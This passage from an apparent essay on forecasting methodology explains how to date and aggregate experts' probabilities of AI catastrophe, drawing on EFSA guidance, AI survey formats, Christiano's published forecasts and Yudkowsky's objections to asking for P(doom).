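That pool still mixes different events. It includes Yampolskiy's hundred-year forecast, Christiano's, which covers a period starting when somebody builds powerful AI, and Bengio's, which depends partly on whether human-level AI arrives within ten years.

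Suppose ten experts all hold the invented curve, give AGI an 80 percent chance of ever arriving and think that nothing else could cause the catastrophe. An expert who takes the question to mean "ever" says 20 percent, one who takes it to mean "this century" says 15, and one who takes it to mean "if somebody builds AGI" says 25. If four experts choose the first reading, four the second and two the third, the average is 19 percent. If a year of news about AGI then leads six to choose the third reading, while three choose the first and one the second, the average rises to 22.5 percent. A newspaper could report that experts had become more worried, although none had changed their mind. Giving everyone the same undated question removes differences in wording, but experts can still interpret it differently.

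| Method | Mean for 2050 | What it assumes about the three who gave no date |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds, any reading | 4.2–34.2% | Nothing |
| Bounds, eventual reading | 4.2–13.7% | They mean "ever" (or another period that lasts until 2050 or later) |
| Multiple imputation | 8.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points from the missing dates | They mean "ever", and their timing resembles that of people who gave both figures |
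| Hierarchical model | Depends on the prior | Their curves resemble other experts' curves, and the prior for what they mean is about right |
| Leaving them out | 6% | They would average the same as the seven (if the result stands for all ten) |
| Separate pool | None | They all mean the same thing (if the undated average is to be a probability of anything) |

The ratios used to get 8.4 percent are invented, and until somebody collects real ones, a compiler can't defend that figure over 6 or 11 percent. The bounds don't need such data, and they also show whether the problem is worth more work. If one forecaster in twenty gives no date and says "20 percent", the range on the eventual reading is one percentage point wide, and a better model could hardly improve the aggregate. If three forecasters in ten give no date and one of them says "50 percent", the range is wider than the dated average,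 and the compiler would learn more by emailing those three to ask what date they meant than by using any of these methods.

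## How should experts be asked so that the date is not lost?

The cheapest way to put a date on the expert's "20 percent" is to write to her and ask. A compiler needs only four questions:

1. Which event do you mean? It could be the death of everyone, the death of most people or a permanent loss of control to AI, for example.
2. What are you assuming? Is this your overall view of what will happen, or does it assume that somebody builds AGI, or that governments do nothing?
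3. By when would it have to happen? "Ever" and "I had no period in mind" are both useful answers.
4. For that event and those assumptions, what is your probability by the end of 2030, by the end of 2050, by the end of 2100, and ever?

The question about the period the expert had in mind comes before the list of years because the list might suggest a period to her. The last question asks for the probability of catastrophe by each date, not for how much of her 20 percent falls before it, because an answer of "10 percent" to the latter could mean 10 of the 20 percentage points or a tenth of them, which is 2.

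Suppose she replies that she means her overall view of the chance of extinction at any time, and gives 1, 12, 18 and 20 percent. The compiler can put her 12 percent directly into an aggregate for 2050. Converting her undated figure with the LEAP panel's timeline would have given 8 to 10 percent instead. Her figures also pass two simple checks. They never fall as the dates get later, and the last one matches the 20 percent she gave in the interview. If she had written 25 percent for "ever", she might have changed her mind since the interview or originally meant a shorter period, and the compiler would have to ask which.

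A second number can change the picture a lot. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly told a podcast in 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12 percent and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9. A listener who thought that too much of his risk came before 2050 gave 60 and 10 percent. The two seem far apart on P(doom), where one number is five times the other, but they nearly agree about 2050. (Part of the difference may come from the event, because "doom" can include futures in which people survive.)

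Many experts won't reply. For the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom picked 28 people who had ignored the questionnaire and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did. Someone who has already given a number in public may be more willing, but the compiler should still write first to the people whose answers matter most.

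The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends ranking the unknowns in a model by how much each could change the result. The result is calculated with one unknown set low and then high, while the others stay at their best estimates. The unknowns that change the result most get a full expert elicitation, which takes too much time and money to use for all of them. In the pool of ten forecasters, three gave undated answers of 20, 25 and 50 percent. If these are eventual probabilities, they could move the mean for 2050 by up to 2, 2.5 and 5 points respectively. Emailing the person who said 50 percent could therefore settle more than emailing the other two combined.

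### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who study how to make choices under uncertainty, have a test for whether a question is clear enough to be given a probability. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows the whole future but can't read minds. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

The question "Will AI cause doom?" does not define doom precisely enough for even a clairvoyant to date it. Suppose the clairvoyant sees that a company loses control of its AI systems in 2045, that a war fought largely by those systems kills a third of humanity in 2070, and that the survivors' descendants live comfortably but decide nothing important until the last of them dies in 2300. Some people would date the doom to 2045, others to 2070 and others to 2300. An expert who gives doom a 20 percent chance may or may not be counting this future as a catastrophe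 by 2050.

"Will AI have killed every human by the end of 2050?" is much better, and here the clairvoyant would say no. "Will AI ever kill every human?" is just as clear, because the clairvoyant can see to the end of time. The test is more lenient than scoring, which needs an answer that people can learn. A question without a date can pass the test if it says "ever", but "20 percent chance of doom" fails because it gives neither a date nor "ever".

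Conditional questions are harder because the condition may never be met. If nobody ever builds AGI, a clairvoyant who sees only the actual future can't say whether AGI would have killed everyone. The same problem arises with "if governments do nothing" once governments act. A compiler who asks for a conditional probability should therefore also ask for the overall one.

EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) similarly requires a question to be clear enough that somebody could determine its true answer, "at least in principle". A question about a future event must therefore include a period or the word "ever". In EFSA's procedure for consulting experts, the question is worded before the experts are chosen, so nobody has to work out afterwards what they were answering. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance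 on Uncertainty Analysis* adds that uncertainty is "personal and temporal", meaning that it belongs to particular people at a particular time. A compiler should therefore record the day of each answer as well as the period it covers.

### Four ways to ask about time

A clear question can still ask about time in different ways. The table shows how someone who believes the invented curve would answer four question designs. The last row assumes that the danger comes only with AGI and follows it immediately.

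| Design | Question | Answer | What a compiler must add to get 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | How likely is it by 2030, 2050, 2100 and ever? | 2%, 8%, 15%, 20% | Nothing |
| Fixed probabilities | By what year does the probability reach 5%, 10% and 25%? | 2040, 2064, never | A straight line between 2040 and 2064, which gives about 7% |
| Two parts | How likely is it ever? If it happens, by what year are the odds even? | 20%, 2064 | The spread of dates around 2064 |
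| Period from an event | How likely is it within ten years of AGI? | 20% | The chance of AGI by 2050, and any delay before the harm |

Fixed dates are the best choice for someone who already knows which years the aggregate will cover. Asking about several dates at once also makes it harder for respondents to ignore the period, as some seem to do in surveys. However, forecasters then have to put a number on very small chances, such as the one for 2030.

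Fixed probabilities avoid that, but they need an option for people who think the probability will never get that high. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's survey asked for the years by which people saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Two people ticked "never" for 10 percent, seven for 50 percent and 28 for 90 percent.

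Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean cannot include them, and very late years distort it. The mean year for a 90 percent chance was 2183, over a century after the published median of 2075. A median can include "never" by treating it as later than any year. If the published median also leaves out the 28 "never" answers, including them would move it to about the 60th percentile of the years people gave. The problem would be worse in a survey about catastrophe. A compiler could avoid it by turning each person's answers into a cumulative probability curve that can level off below 100 percent, and then averaging the curves at 2050.

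One question in the same questionnaire measured time from an event. Respondents assumed that the machine exists and gave the chance that machines far better than people in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30. The medians were 10 and 75 percent. But the question about harm covered only the impact "in the long run", so the answers give no date for a catastrophe. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. Group averages ranged from 6 percent among members of a Greek association of AI researchers to 24 percent among people who had attended conferences on AGI.

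A survey can ask how likely an event is by a fixed date, or when its probability will reach a fixed level. The two formats should produce the same curve, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that fixed dates also produced later forecasts in earlier rounds. The gap between formats was larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If a catastrophe had a 20 percent chance of immediately following such machines, its probability would reach 10 percent in 2040 with fixed probabilities and in 2057 with fixed dates. AI Impacts compared the formats only for timelines, so the gap could be different for a direct question about catastrophe. Until someone measures it, a compiler should record the format of each forecast.

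The two-part design, which the Forecasting Research Institute used for AGI, separates how dangerous someone thinks AI is from when she expects the danger. It works well for an expert who has thought hard about the risk but little about its timing. One date doesn't show how her forecast is spread over time, however, because even odds by 2064 could mean that nearly all the danger lies between 2055 and 2075. Asking for the years by which she sees a 25 and a 75 percent chance would help. On the invented curve, those are 2040 and 2100.

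### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano's 2023 forecasts show how much an expert can convey with periods that start at an event. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes him telling a podcast that there was maybe "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. He gave no period, and the headline included only the top of his range. Because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast, Christiano wrote out a full set, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. In that set, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

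| Outcome | Probability | Made up of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later | None stated |
| Most humans die | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from deaths without one, 15% from other causes, such as a permanent dystopia | Within ten years of powerful AI |

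The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some outcomes twice. For example, the 11 percent for deaths in a takeover is part of both the 22 and the 20. Christiano also made his assumptions fairly clear. The figures are his overall view and allow for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would have put the chance of one by human-built systems at about 50 percent instead of 15. By "most humans" he meant more than half, but a note in the volunteer-edited table of P(doom) estimates gives his 20 percent as the chance of human extinction.

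Because the first row gives no period, dividing 11 by 22 may understate the share of takeovers that kill most people. As one reader noticed, the 11 percent covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. If there were another 3 percent chance of such deaths later, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64 percent, rather than half. When someone else asked about the period, Christiano replied that almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years, but that his views weren't precise enough to separate it from the rest.

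To date Christiano's 20 percent forecast for mass deaths, a compiler needs the chance of powerful AI by each year and how long the deaths would take to follow. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and most people died in 2054, the deaths would count toward Christiano's forecast but not toward an aggregate for 2050. If the 20 percent assumes that powerful AI arrives, the LEAP panel's timeline for AGI gives a 4 to 8 percent probability of mass deaths by 2050, depending on how soon they follow. With an 80 percent chance of powerful AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, the result would instead be 16 to 18 percent.

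The 22 percent takeover figure includes takeovers before AI has made human mental work obsolete, so some of that probability may fall before the ten years begin. Christiano could resolve most of this uncertainty by adding his own probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, or at least his timeline for powerful AI.

### The case against asking

Some people who take the danger seriously dislike being asked for a number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and then they started trading P(doom)s. He objects that a useful probability depends on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have very different pictures of the future. He also thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a number can harm one's thinking, that most people lack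 the training to give a meaningful one, and that in practice the number works like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer his P(doom) because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

The first two objections are good reasons to ask for more detail. The compiler's script includes a question about the expert's assumptions. Two people who both say "20 percent" but give 2 and 19 percent for 2050 can see that they expect different futures, though they would still have to explain why. One commenter on the thread argued that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, but found probabilities that assume particular facts and policies more useful.

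Such conditional numbers can mislead too, because the condition can get lost in quotation as easily as a date. The post that reproduces the thread recommends distinguishing the overall risk from the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques. Another commenter pointed out that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, and worried that people would quote the answer as a forecast of what will really happen.

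Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. This question is a good way to start a conversation because the answer shows what someone thinks the problem is, but it too fails the clairvoyance test. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. One of them added "this century" while trying to make the question clearer. Even a perfectly clear version would produce a list of policies, which nobody can average into a probability for 2050.

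Forecasters' lack of training is a more serious problem for a compiler. EFSA trains its experts in probability judgements before it asks for any, and a compiler can't do that in a short email. The compiler can at least ask whether the forecaster has practised on questions with known answers, and report the answer beside her forecast.

Asking for more numbers can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. Christiano said readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. If the expert has never thought about dates, her "1, 12, 18 and 20 percent" may be four guesses made to fill in the form. It is better to let her give ranges. If she says "5 to 15 percent by 2050", the compiler has a range of 10 points, whereas an undated 20 percent could mean anything from 0 to 20 percent by 2050, even if he knows that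 it is an eventual probability. People tend to make their ranges too narrow, so EFSA advises its own staff to choose ranges that they think are at least twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The expert could apply that rule by treating the number she would reach after a week's thought as the true value.

Every extra question also takes up respondents' time. AI Impacts asked each researcher about only four of its 39 tasks to keep the survey short. A survey on catastrophe could likewise ask most people about one date, and ask a random few hundred for the probability by 2030, by 2050, by 2100 and at any time. The smaller group's answers would show how much of the probability people give to an eventual catastrophe falls before 2050, information that multiple imputation lacks.

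Some experts will refuse to answer, whatever the format. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating their questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". If sceptics refuse more often than worried people do, the aggregate estimate will be too high, so a compiler should publish the refusals and the reasons for them.

Nanda's objection is strongest against numbers that an interviewer demands on the spot. An expert asked by email can take a week to answer, give a range, or say that she has no view about 2050. If she has no view, the compiler should stop trying to convert her 20 percent into a dated forecast, because other people's timelines can't show what she believes.
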